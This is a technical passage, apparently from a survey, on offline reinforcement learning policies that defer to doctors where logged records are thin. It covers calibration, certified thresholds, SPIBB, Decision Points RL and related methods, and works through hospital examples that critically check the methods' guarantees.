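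A random split makes the calibration records exchangeable with other records from the same log, which can give false reassurance. If 40 patients made ten visits each and the hospital splits the visits at random, most calibration visits belong to patients whose other visits were used to train the predictor, so its errors on them will be smaller than on a new patient. A learned policy causes a similar problem because it leads to situations that were rare under the logging policy. Upadhyay mentions two extensions for changed conditions. One gives more weight to calibration errors from situations that will be common under the new policy, and the other adjusts $\hat q$ continually as new errors arrive. Logs that record outcomes only for the actions taken need further corrections.

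### Average interval coverage can hide a failure

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose that 90% of patients have a common condition and 10% have a rare one whose course is much harder to predict. If the intervals contain the true stay for 98% of the first group and 18% of the second, overall coverage is $0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.18$, or 90%. This happens easily when the same $\hat q$ is used for everyone, because most of the calibration errors come from patients with the common condition. The intervals are then too wide for the patients the system predicts well and far too narrow for those it predicts badly, whom it should hand over to humans.

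The hospital can compute a separate $\hat q$ for each condition if it knows which groups matter and has enough calibration patients in each. Some conformal methods also let the interval width vary from case to case by first estimating how spread out the outcomes are. If those estimates are good, the intervals will fit each patient better, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

Calibrating value estimates can go wrong in the same way. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such estimates calibrated if, among states with similar estimated values, the estimate agrees on average with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related correction to importance weights and tests it on 12 combinations of dataset and policy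 for simulated robots. The correction reduced the error in the estimated policy value in 11 of them, but the results depended on the effective sample size, the number of records that effectively support an estimate. The average error fell by 80.8% where this number was high and by 74.7% where it was moderate, but rose by 16.8% where it was low. For one of the four estimation methods, the calibration error fell while the error in the policy value more than doubled, from 0.465 to 1.03.

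### Rescaling disagreement with held-out errors

*UNIQ* combines an ensemble with a conformal quantile to make pessimism depend on the state. It builds on implicit Q-learning, a method that controls its pessimism with one setting for all states. Upadhyay trains several value networks and measures their disagreement $\sigma(s)$ in each state. On a held-out fifth of the data, he then computes how far the estimated value of each state is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The 90th percentile of these differences is $\hat q$, and the uncertainty score is

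$$u(s)=\frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}$$

(with a tiny constant added to $\hat q$ to avoid dividing by zero). The algorithm is more pessimistic in states with a higher $u(s)$.

The conformal guarantee applies to the next held-out difference, not to $\sigma(s)$. Upadhyay acknowledges this and calls the step "a global rescaling" rather than a conformal guarantee for each state. Dividing every state's disagreement by the same number cannot change the order of the states, and can only make scores more comparable between tasks with different reward scales.

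Across nine robot-control datasets, *UNIQ* averaged 85.2 points, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning and 92.9 for the best method in the comparison, which uses a much larger ensemble. It is unclear whether the rescaling contributed. With the weight of an additional penalty set to 1, the method scored 13.7 with rescaling and 16.1 without it on one Hopper dataset, and averaged 48.0 with rescaling and 45.2 without it over four datasets. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of three points could be chance. Upadhyay presents the rescaling as critical because the full method scored 59.3 on the same Hopper dataset, compared with 16.1 without rescaling. But the full method used a penalty weight of 0 in that run, and the weight clearly affected the Hopper score far more than the rescaling did.

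### Certified thresholds

If the score is used only to decide which cases the system keeps, the designer can test a threshold directly instead of calibrating the score. The designer applies a candidate threshold to held-out cases, counts the errors among those the system would have kept, and computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate for kept cases. The threshold passes if the bound is below the highest acceptable error rate.

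Suppose the system would have kept 500 held-out cases and been wrong on 10 of them, an observed error rate of 2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of about 7.5%. Because each case is either right or wrong, the number of errors has a binomial distribution, which allows an exact bound. This bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, is about 3.4%, the error rate at which 10 or fewer errors in 500 cases would have a probability of 5%. If the limit on the error rate is 5%, the threshold fails under Hoeffding's bound but passes under the exact one.

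Designers usually try several thresholds, and the one with the best result may have been lucky. *Learn then Test*, a procedure that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with this as a multiple-testing problem. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, describe its steps:

1. Fix a list of $N$ candidate thresholds before looking at the held-out results.
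2. For each candidate, compute a p-value, the highest probability of results at least this good if the candidate did not meet the requirement.
3. Keep the candidates whose p-value is at most $\delta/N$.
4. Choose the cheapest of those that remain, for example the one that defers least.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold that passes the test meets the requirement, so the designer can choose among them by any criterion. With 20 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the exact bound for 10 errors in 500 rises to about 4.5%, still below the 5% limit, while Hoeffding's rises to 9.7%. If a candidate must meet two requirements, such as a minimum success rate and a maximum deferral rate, its p-value is the larger of the p-values for the two requirements.

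The procedure doesn't require the score to have any of the four properties. A poorly ordered score only makes it less likely that a threshold will pass. But the certificate assumes that future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and it applies to the kept cases as a whole, not to each subgroup. If 50 of the 500 patients had a rare condition and accounted for eight of the 10 errors, the error rate among them would be 16%. A low error rate also doesn't show that the system is better than the doctor on the kept cases. The hospital has to measure that separately.

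### Thresholds for language models and agents

Shen's study uses this kind of certificate to decide when a small language model should answer by itself and when it should defer to a human. Eleven models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions that invite common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. For each model and test, Shen used 200 questions to choose a threshold, applying the exact binomial bound with a correction for the number of thresholds, and then checked the chosen threshold on the remaining questions.

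With a maximum error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test passed:

| Model and test | Share of questions the model answers | Error rate on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the first row, the model is accurate enough to answer nearly everything, so its confidence has little effect. The third row is the only one where deferral helps much, cutting the error rate from 21.5% on all questions to 14.2% on those the model answers itself. The confidence scores were not very informative. Stated confidence was typically between 80% and 100% regardless of the models' accuracy, and no AUROC was above 0.66.

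No combination passed with a maximum error rate of 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few. With 20 candidate thresholds, about the average number of distinct confidence levels, a model that answered all 200 questions could make at most eight mistakes and still pass, an observed error rate of 4%. When no threshold passes, Shen's system defers every question to the human. The study included no people, so it doesn't show whether they would have answered the deferred questions better.

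A certificate for one task cannot be transferred to another. Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA for five models, and all five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Recalibrating the confidence on the new task brought one model from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, because the main problem was the scale of its confidence. Recalibration did not help another model, which was about 30 points over, because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

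Agents take many steps in a row, and a single bad step can ruin the rest. In *ReDAct* (2026), Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues have a smaller language model propose each action, and a larger model takes over the step when the proposal's perplexity is too high. Perplexity measures how improbable the proposal's words were under the smaller model. They had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect. The perplexity of the proposed action distinguished correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the perplexity of the reasoning that led to it.

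The threshold was set on 100 calibration episodes so that the agent would call the larger model five times per episode on average. This limits calls rather than errors. Thresholds aren't tested against an error limit, so the method doesn't guarantee how often the agent succeeds. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, the agent matched the larger model's success rate while calling it for only about 15% of steps. In a grid world with a locked door, the smaller model succeeded in 85.5% of episodes alone and in 95% when it deferred to GPT-5.2 by perplexity. But it also succeeded in 93% when it deferred at random, so most of the improvement came from using the larger model, not from using perplexity to decide when to call it.

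In the household tasks, the agent deferred mostly late in the episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the smaller model becomes less certain as it gets deeper into a failing attempt, so the larger model often takes over after things have already gone wrong. Deferral also changes the situations that follow. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold on episodes in which the smaller model took every step. When the larger model took some of the steps, the distribution of uncertainty scores shifted slightly, so the number of calls to the larger model differed slightly from the target.

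Farzaneh and Simeone avoid this mismatch by running the complete system, including deferral, once for every candidate setting. They also treat a whole episode as one observation, so the steps within it can depend on each other. Their agent runs a 7-billion-parameter model on a local device and can pass a step to a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model in the cloud. One threshold determines when the agent stops reasoning, and another when it defers. *Learn then Test* selects pairs of thresholds that meet both a minimum success rate and a maximum deferral rate of 70%, with a failure probability of 10%.

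Even with such a generous deferral limit, the guarantee requires a stricter limit on the calibration data. The test on a set of programming problems used 154 calibration episodes and 45 candidate pairs of settings. Because the method uses Hoeffding's inequality for the deferral rate, a pair could pass only if the agent deferred in at most about 56% of the calibration episodes. The selected settings met both requirements on average. They used 64% fewer reasoning tokens than a version that calibrated deferral alone and made less than half as many calls to the cloud. Stopping early seems to have improved deferral too, because the local model tended to become overconfident in poor actions when it reasoned for longer.

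If no pair of thresholds passes, Farzaneh and Simeone's agent reasons at full length and acts without deferring. They call this conservative because it can never exceed the limit on cloud calls. But it does not guarantee a success rate, and it removes the larger model's help just when no setting has passed the tests for both requirements. For a hospital, where a wrong decision is worse than taking up a doctor's time, Shen's default of deferring every case would be safer.

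## Policies that defer where the records are thin

A certified threshold determines which cases a finished system handles itself. A learning algorithm can also decide when to defer while it is still learning what to recommend, and this may change its recommendations. For example, if doctors will take over after an operation, the system can recommend the operation without knowing how to treat everything that may follow. The simplest designs count the records for each situation and defer where there are few. Others estimate how likely the doctor is to do better than the system, and they often refer different patients to the doctor.

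### Keeping current practice below a minimum count

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow a learned policy to depart from current practice only where the log has enough records. Their algorithm, SPIBB, needs the log, a minimum count $N$ and the probabilities with which current practice chooses each action. It works as follows:

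1. Mark every state-action pair that has fewer than $N$ records.
2. Estimate from the log the average reward of each pair and the probabilities of the states that follow it.
3. In each state, give every marked action the same probability as current practice does.
4. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

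Suppose $N$ is 100 and doctors treated 1,000 patients of one type, 800 with drug A, 150 with B and 50 with C. The new policy gives C to 5% of patients, as before, however good or bad C looks, and gives the other 95% whichever of A and B looks better. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may reduce the use of marked actions but not increase it. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but it has no guarantee.

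For SPIBB itself they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than current practice by at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\hat\Delta .$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude a policy's value can have, and $\hat\Delta$ is the improvement that the fitted model predicts. The factor $2^{|S|}$ comes from a union bound over every possible set of next states.

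Nobody knows $\hat\Delta$ before running the algorithm. Leaving it out and solving for $N$ gives

$$N=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

A small problem might have 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a $\delta$ of 5%. If the allowed loss is a tenth of $V_{\max}$, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 25.6, so $N$ is about 33 million. The dataset would need that many records of each state-action pair that the policy is to change.

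Laroche and colleagues used values of $N$ from about 5 to 20 in their experiments. With $N=10$, the first term of $\zeta$ is 181 times $V_{\max}$, although no policy can lose more than twice $V_{\max}$. The bound falls below $2V_{\max}$ only at about 82,000 records per pair.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, tighten the analysis without changing the algorithm. In the proof, they replace each step that has many possible next states with a chain of steps that each have two, which changes the term inside the logarithm from $2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}$ to $8|S|^2|A|^2$. In the small problem this lowers $N$ to about 18 million. A second bound, which uses the exact distribution for two outcomes, lowers it further. But for 100 states they still need over 10 million records per pair. They call this infeasible and treat $N$ as a setting to tune. They also warn that the guarantee for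 a softer version of SPIBB, which mixes the old and new policies, relies on an assumption that rarely holds.

A tuned $N$ has no known failure probability, so the evidence for SPIBB comes from experiments. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares, where current practice scores 0.4 and the best policy scores 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated each test on 100,000 random logs and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%. An algorithm with no safeguard beat current practice on average but sometimes learned disastrous policies, because some actions appeared only once or twice even in large logs. SPIBB matched or beat current practice even in the worst 1% of runs, except that it fell slightly short when $N$ was low and the log had only ten trajectories.

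SPIBB was also easier to tune than a method that subtracts a pessimism penalty for rarely tried actions. With a penalty weight of 0.003, that method did as well as SPIBB on average, though it had some catastrophic runs on small logs. With a weight of 0.004 or more, it stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. With a weight of 0.002 or less, it behaved like the algorithm with no safeguard.

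No state recurs exactly in a simulated helicopter task, so Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a sum of similarities to nearby records. A standard neural network method produced a much worse policy than the existing one. The SPIBB version improved the average result when $N$ was at least 1, and the results of the worst tenth of runs when $N$ was at least 8.

A hospital would have more trouble with SPIBB's other requirement, the probabilities with which doctors choose treatments, since no doctor can state them. Sharma and colleagues found in their own gridworld that SPIBB's worst results got worse when it had to estimate these probabilities from the log. SPIBB also copies doctors' past choices instead of asking the doctors. It would give C to a random 5% of patients, while the doctors presumably had reasons for choosing the patients who got it. If those reasons aren't in the file,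 SPIBB can do worse than the doctors did.

### An explicit signal to defer

Sharma and colleagues' own algorithm, Decision Points RL, returns poorly recorded states to the doctors and does not need to know their probabilities. It may recommend action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$n(s,a)\ge N\qquad\text{and}\qquad\hat Q(s,a)\ge\hat V(s).$$

The first condition sets a minimum number of records. In the second, $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the average outcome after doctors took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the average outcome of all patients who passed through that state. If no action meets both conditions, the algorithm outputs "DEFER" for that state.

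In the hospital with 400 records of treatment A and 20 of B, 297 of the 420 patients (70.7%) recovered. With $N=50$, B has too few records, and A's recovery rate of 70.0% is just below the average, so the system defers. With $N=20$, B meets both conditions and the system recommends it. SPIBB with $N=50$ would keep giving B to about 5% of patients at random.

When several actions qualify in the same state, the algorithm chooses between them using a reduced decision process that contains only the states where it may act. It estimates from the log how long patients take to get from one such state to the next, and what reward they collect on the way while doctors make the decisions. Unlike pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm therefore accounts for handovers to doctors when it plans. It can choose the good forest in Sharma and colleagues' example because only the first step needs many records.

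The guarantee is again relative to current practice. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy loses at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac1N\ln\frac{C}{\delta}},$$

where $C$ is the number of state-action pairs with at least $N$ records. Pairs with fewer records don't enter the bound, because the system never recommends them, and where it defers it does exactly as well as the doctors. In the problem with 25 states and four actions, even if all 100 pairs qualify, limiting the loss to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ takes about 304,000 records per pair, roughly a hundredth of SPIBB's requirement.

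That is still far more than the algorithm uses in practice. With $N=50$, 100 qualifying pairs, a discount factor of 0.9 and a $\delta$ of 5%, the bound is 3.9 times $V_{\max}$. (The last line of the published proof has $2N$ in place of $N$, which would make the bound 2.8 times $V_{\max}$.) Rewards are never negative in this setting, so no policy can lose more than $V_{\max}$ and the bound is uninformative.

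The second condition requires only that an action's average be at least as high as the overall average. It makes no allowance for chance, and the minimum count does not fix this. An action with 50 records and a one-point lead passes, although a lead that small over 50 patients could easily be due to chance, while an action with a 40-point lead fails if it has only 49 records.

Sharma and colleagues tested Decision Points RL on a grid of 100 squares. The logs came from a "careless" expert that moved perfectly except in a few squares, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. Over 500 random logs, the algorithm matched the other methods on average and did better in the worst 5% of cases. A careless expert suits the algorithm because all the room for improvement is in a few squares that the expert visits often.

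The algorithm consistently learned good policies on five Atari games, with 100,000 recorded steps for each. It is unclear how hard this test was, because the main text describes an expert who takes the worst action half the time, whereas the appendix describes an even mixture of a fully trained player and a partly trained one, which would make far fewer bad moves. No state recurs exactly in these games, so the algorithm counts records within a chosen distance of the current state. This version adds an error term to the bound to account for differences between neighbouring states, and chooses each action as if doctors will make all the later decisions.

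The medical test used records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The algorithm learned from 500 patients and could choose among 16 combinations of fluids and drugs. With $N=50$ it deferred more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method compared whose estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' decisions. Sharma and colleagues see the high deferral rate as an advantage, because a doctor can review the few changes the algorithm proposes. But no patient received the recommended treatments, so the result is an off-policy estimate, with the difficulties of judging one policy from records of another.

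A policy that mostly defers should at least be easier to evaluate this way. Each training patient had about 58 recorded steps, so a system that acts at 5% of them makes about three decisions per patient. At every other step it leaves the choice to the doctor, so the importance ratio is 1, and the product of ratios is much less likely to become very large.

### Deferring before the harm is visible

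Counting records in the current state can miss a danger several steps ahead. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, give an example with eight states, one with a reward of −5 and the rest with a reward of 1. In three of the harmless states, the system's policy makes choices that raise the chance of reaching the bad state. A rule based only on the next reward would not defer in those three states. It would defer once the patient had reached the bad state, when the doctor could no longer prevent the loss.

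Their method, sequential learning-to-defer, starts from a fixed policy that developers trained elsewhere and that the hospital may not alter, perhaps for regulatory reasons. At every step it compares deferring now with acting now and reconsidering at the next step. It defers in state $s$ at time $t$ if

$$\Pr\big(V_t^{\text{act}}(s)<V_t^{\text{defer}}(s)-c\;\big|\;\text{log}\big)>\tau ,$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking and $\tau$ is a threshold. Both values include everything that happens later, on the assumption that the system will go on applying the same rule.

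The probability comes from a Bayesian model of how patients' conditions change. For each state, action and time, the model starts with a prior over the probabilities of the next state and updates it with the logged counts. The algorithm then draws many complete models from the posterior. These are nearly the same where records are plentiful but differ widely where records are thin. The algorithm computes both values in every sampled model, working backwards from the last step. The probability it compares with $\tau$ is the share of sampled models in which the value of deferring is higher by more than $c$.

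Suppose the system would give treatment B and the doctor would give A. If every recovery rate is equally likely beforehand, the 420 records imply a probability of about 9% that A is really better, and about 4% that it is better by more than five percentage points. With a $\tau$ of 5%, the system therefore defers if there is no penalty for asking and acts if the penalty is five points.

Whether thin records lead to deferral depends heavily on $\tau$. If the log contained no patients who had received B, the probability that A is better would be 70%. Adding one patient who received B and recovered would lower it to 49%. A system with $\tau=0.5$ and no penalty for asking would then give B to everyone because of one recovery, which is the mistake that pessimism penalties are meant to prevent. A hospital that wants the system to defer where records are thin has to set $\tau$ low.

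Joshi and colleagues tested the method on their synthetic example, on a diabetes simulator in which the patient's response to insulin drifts during the day, and on two questions about HIV treatment with records of about 33,000 patients. Each cell gives the value of the resulting decisions, with the deferral rate in brackets:

| Method | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, first question | HIV, second question |
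|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential learning-to-defer | 8.03 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| Same, looking only at the next reward | 5.58 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| Same, with a single sampled model | 8.01 (51%) | 36.7 (30%) | 9.3 (52%) | 6.5 (37%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.37 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
| System alone | −1.80 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
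| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |

In the synthetic example, the policy and the expert together do better than either alone when the method looks ahead. The version that considers only the next reward defers at every step, so it does about as well as the expert. For diabetes, where a dose shows its effect quickly, looking ahead improves results very little, if at all. In the first HIV question, the margins of error for the method and for the expert alone overlap.

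The third row shows how much the uncertainty from limited records matters. With a single sampled model, the system treats its estimates as exact and allows only for chance in the patient's course. This hardly changes the value in the synthetic and diabetes tests, but makes a large difference for HIV. Joshi and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in the outcome came from limited data at the first deferral of one sample patient in each of the two simulations. The share was only about 1%, so more records of the same kind would not have prevented these deferrals.

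No human expert took part in any of these tests. Learned policies stood in for the expert in the synthetic and diabetes tests, and a standard or clinician-supplied drug therapy was used for HIV. The method assumes that whoever takes over will follow the modelled expert policy. It also fits a separate model for each time step, which lets it track changing conditions but leaves fewer records for each estimate.

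### A test against the doctors' usual choice

*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that also draws models from a Bayesian posterior and works backwards from the last step, but learns its own policy as it goes. In each state, the algorithm selects the action that is best under the most models in one half of the sample. It then uses the other half to test the hypothesis that this action is no better than the one doctors chose most often. It departs from the doctors' usual choice only if the probability of that hypothesis is below a risk level $\alpha$.

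If asking a human carries no penalty, this is much the same as Joshi and colleagues' rule with $\tau$ equal to $\alpha$. Sonabend-W and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1%, 5% and 10%, so a treatment with no records or a single success would not pass. The hospital's 420 records gave 9%, so the system gives B at $\alpha=10\%$ and keeps A at 5%. The vote and the test use different sampled models, but all come from the same log, so the split does not protect against a misleading log the way held-out patients would.

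The risk level is also conditional on the log and the prior, so it can be trusted only if the prior is reasonable. It is not a finite-sample bound on the probability of failure. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), one referee of *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* objected that the theory seemed to require the prior to match the distribution from which the true process comes, which nobody knows in practice. Sonabend-W and colleagues reply in the paper that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but that is little help where the records are thin and the prior still determines the result.

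Their theorem bounds the total regret over $n$ patients, each with $H$ steps, by a constant times

$$H|S|\sqrt{|A|\,n\ln(|S||A|n)} .$$

The theorem compares the algorithm with an ideal policy that runs the same test but knows the true process. It shows that the algorithm approaches this policy as $n$ grows, but not that the algorithm outperforms the doctors.

The main medical test, on sepsis, had 1,000 states, 25 actions, ten steps and about 10,400 training patients. Without its unknown constant, the formula gives an average of over 2,000 points per patient, although no patient's total reward can exceed 10. With only about four records per state-action pair on average, the algorithm hardly ever departed from the doctors' usual choice, and it avoided the large losses of several methods that departed more often. Sonabend-W and colleagues conclude that nobody could do better than the doctors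 with the information in that log.

They also tested the algorithm on Riverswim, a task with six states in which the reward for swimming upstream is large but hard to reach. The algorithm did well across logs of varying quality. Simply imitating the logged behaviour also did well on Riverswim, but it did worse than the algorithm on sepsis.

When the test fails, the system falls back on the doctors' most common action and carries it out itself. A doctor who would have made an exception for this patient can do so only if the hospital treats a failed test as a reason to call a doctor.

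### Learning where doctors do well

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) is a study of antibiotics in which the thinness of the records plays no direct part. It used 15,806 samples from women with urinary tract infections at two Boston hospitals. Doctors have to prescribe before the laboratory results arrive, but the results later show which of four antibiotics would have worked. The researchers therefore knew the outcome of every option for every patient, information that ordinary logs never contain.

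An antibiotic earns a reward of 0.92 if it works and another 0.08 if it is a narrow-spectrum drug, because overuse of broad-spectrum drugs breeds resistance. Deferral is simply a fifth action, with the reward

$$r(\text{defer})=r(\text{doctor's prescription})+\lambda .$$

If the doctor prescribed a narrow-spectrum drug that worked, the reward for deferring is $1+\lambda$, which is higher than the reward for prescribing any antibiotic. If the doctor's drug failed and another would have worked, the reward for prescribing the other drug is much higher than for deferring, as long as $\lambda$ is small. The training data include what each doctor prescribed, but for a new patient the algorithm has to predict from the file whether a doctor is likely to choose well. Raising $\lambda$ makes it defer more often.

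The policies performed well even without deferral. Doctors' prescriptions failed for 11.9% of the test patients, and doctors used broad-spectrum drugs in 33.6% of cases. One learned policy's prescriptions failed for 8.9% of patients, and it used broad-spectrum drugs in 30.4% of cases.

When the algorithm could defer, Boominathan and colleagues compared it with doctors only on the patients it kept. When it deferred 45% of patients, its failure rate on the rest was 2.0 percentage points lower than the doctors'. When it deferred 85%, the difference was 3.1 points. At the higher rate, the algorithm kept the patients it could help most, but it kept so few that it would prevent only about five failed treatments per 1,000 patients, compared with 11 at the lower rate. Deferring 85% of patients makes sense only if doctors would otherwise ignore the system, and the researchers do cite the fatigue that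 too many computer alerts cause.

The system could get the reward for deferring from an ordinary log, which records how the doctor's own choice turned out. But it would have to estimate the rewards for the other drugs, because the log doesn't include them. Those estimates would be poor where records are thin, and this design includes no way for the system to detect that.

### Abstaining where near-best policies disagree

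Sawarni and colleagues use uncertainty about which policy is best. The user picks a class of simple policies, such as small decision trees, but usually cannot determine from the log which of them is best. If several policies have nearly the same estimated value but recommend different treatments for a patient, the system can abstain on that patient. The algorithm has two stages, each using a separate half of the records.

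In the first stage, it estimates the value of each policy by importance weighting and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimate. It then keeps every policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\hat V(\hat\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\le\frac{c}{\kappa}\Big(\epsilon_n^2+\epsilon_n\sqrt{D(\pi,\hat\pi)}\Big),\qquad\epsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $c$ is an unspecified constant, $d$ measures how flexible the class of policies is, and $\kappa$ is the smallest propensity allowed for either treatment. $D(\pi,\hat\pi)$ is the average difference between the two policies' weighted outcomes. Policies that differ for only a few patients must have similar values, so the tolerance is smaller for them.

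In the second stage, the algorithm turns each remaining policy into an abstaining one, which follows $\hat\pi$ where the original policy agrees with it and abstains where they differ. It returns the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value on the second half of the records, including the bonus $p$ for every abstention.

Suppose every policy in the class treats patients above some age. A cut-off of 60 looks best, but any cut-off from 55 to 66 could be the best given the log. One candidate abstains on patients between 55 and 60, and another on those between 60 and 66. Each candidate is based on comparing $\hat\pi$ with only one rival, so the final policy abstains on only one side of 60.

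With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of the best policy in the class exceeds that of the abstaining policy by at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\ln(n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2} .$$

Ignoring the logarithm, this bound becomes a hundred times smaller with a hundred times as many records. The usual bound for policies that must always choose shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so it would become only ten times smaller.

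The bonus for abstaining makes the faster rate possible. Learning is slow when the two treatments are almost equally good for some patients, because it takes many records to find out which is slightly better. Abstaining on these patients earns more than either treatment, so the algorithm doesn't need to determine which is better. Halving the bonus $p$ doubles the bound, and as $p$ approaches zero the bound becomes useless. Without the bonus, and with a coin toss in place of each abstention, Sawarni and colleagues can prove only the slower $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

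Part of the fast rate therefore comes from how the framework scores policies. The learned policy earns a bonus of $p$ each time it abstains, while the comparison policy is not allowed to abstain and so earns no bonus. If the learned policy abstains on 30% of patients and $p$ is five points, 1.5 points of its value come from the bonus rather than from better patient health.

This method also needs many more records when one treatment is rare. The factor $1/\kappa^2$ is 4 if each treatment went to half of the patients, but 441 if B went to one patient in 21, as in the hospital's log, so achieving the same bound takes roughly 110 times as many records. The hospital cannot calculate the actual number because the bound contains an unspecified constant. When the propensities are unknown, a doubly robust version of the algorithm keeps the fast rate if the models for propensities and outcomes are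 accurate enough. The method handles only two treatments and, like the other designs, relies on independent data.

The reward for abstaining is the average of the two treatments' outcomes plus $p$, which models a coin toss between them with a small bonus, rather than a doctor's decision. Sawarni and colleagues interpret the coin toss as a hedge against outcomes that have changed since the log ended. If outcomes may have shifted by up to $\alpha$ on average, a policy that commits to one treatment could lose $\alpha$, but a coin toss could lose only $\alpha/2$. Planning for the worst case is then equivalent to abstaining with a bonus of $\alpha/2$, so a two-point bonus corresponds to a possible shift of four points.

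To give the method a real fallback, the algorithm replaces every abstention with current practice and tests the resulting policy. It tries several bonuses in turn, from 0 to 0.20 in the experiments. For each one, it uses separate test data to compute an approximate lower confidence bound on the improvement over current practice, corrected for the number of bonuses. It returns the first policy whose bound is above zero. In more than 2,000 synthetic trials, it wrongly approved a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than Thomas and colleagues' tests for a single policy, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer records, a search without abstention did better.

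### What triggers deferral, and whether the doctor's skill counts

| Design | The system defers or falls back when | How the doctor's results enter |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | An action has fewer than $N$ records | Only as the standard for the guarantee |
| Decision Points RL | No action has both $N$ records and an average at least as high as the doctors' | As the doctors' average outcome in that state |
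| Sequential learning-to-defer | The expert is probably better by more than $c$ | As the modelled long-term results of the expert's choices |
| Expert-supervised RL | The system's choice is not clearly better | As the value of the doctors' most common choice |
| Antibiotic study | A doctor is likely to prescribe well | As the result of each doctor's own prescription |
| Policy Learning with Abstention | Near-best policies disagree and the bonus outweighs the gain from choosing | Not at all, unless current practice replaces abstention |

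A low record count is a good reason to defer when the treatment is rare but the condition is common. The hospital can predict the result of deferring because it has many records of how its doctors do with the usual treatment. When the condition itself is rare, the log contains little about either the doctors' results or the alternatives. Decision Points RL still defers to the doctors, so the patient gets the same care as before. SPIBB follows a copy of the doctors' choices, which can do worse than the doctors if the records leave out their reasons. In these cases, doctors can help only with knowledge from outside the log, which none of these designs measures.

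The designs that count records also ignore the doctor's time, so a deferral rate of 95% appears to have no downside. Joshi and colleagues penalize each deferral, while Boominathan and colleagues and Sawarni and colleagues reward it, so the same hospital could get very different deferral rates from the same log. All six designs learn from a fixed log, so the doctor's answer to one deferred case can't improve the next decision, as it could in a system that keeps learning from the help it requests.

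## When logged records are not independent

Requiring at least 50 records protects patients only if the records are independent. If all 50 come from one patient, they provide much less evidence than records from 50 different patients would. If doctors kept using a treatment only because its first few patients did well, its average recovery rate tends to be wrong in a predictable direction.

### Three assumptions about how a log arises

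The strongest common assumption is that single transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) are independent, even within the same patient. A weaker assumption is that whole trajectories are independent and come from one logging policy. The weakest of the three allows adaptive logging, in which doctors change what they prescribe as results come in.

An adaptive log still has to say something about future patients, so the outcomes in it must follow a stable law. Jin and colleagues call this condition compliance, and it is all that their guarantee for pessimistic value iteration requires of the log. For step $h$ of trajectory $i$, it says that

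$$\Pr\big(r_h^i=r,\;s_{h+1}^i=s'\;\big|\;s_h^i,a_h^i,\text{ earlier trajectories at step }h\big)=\Pr\big(r,s'\;\big|\;s_h^i,a_h^i\big),$$

where the right-hand side is the environment's own law. Once we know a patient's state and treatment, the results of earlier patients tell us nothing more about the outcome. Doctors may choose treatments in any way they like, even adversarially, as long as they don't use knowledge about the patient that the recorded state leaves out.

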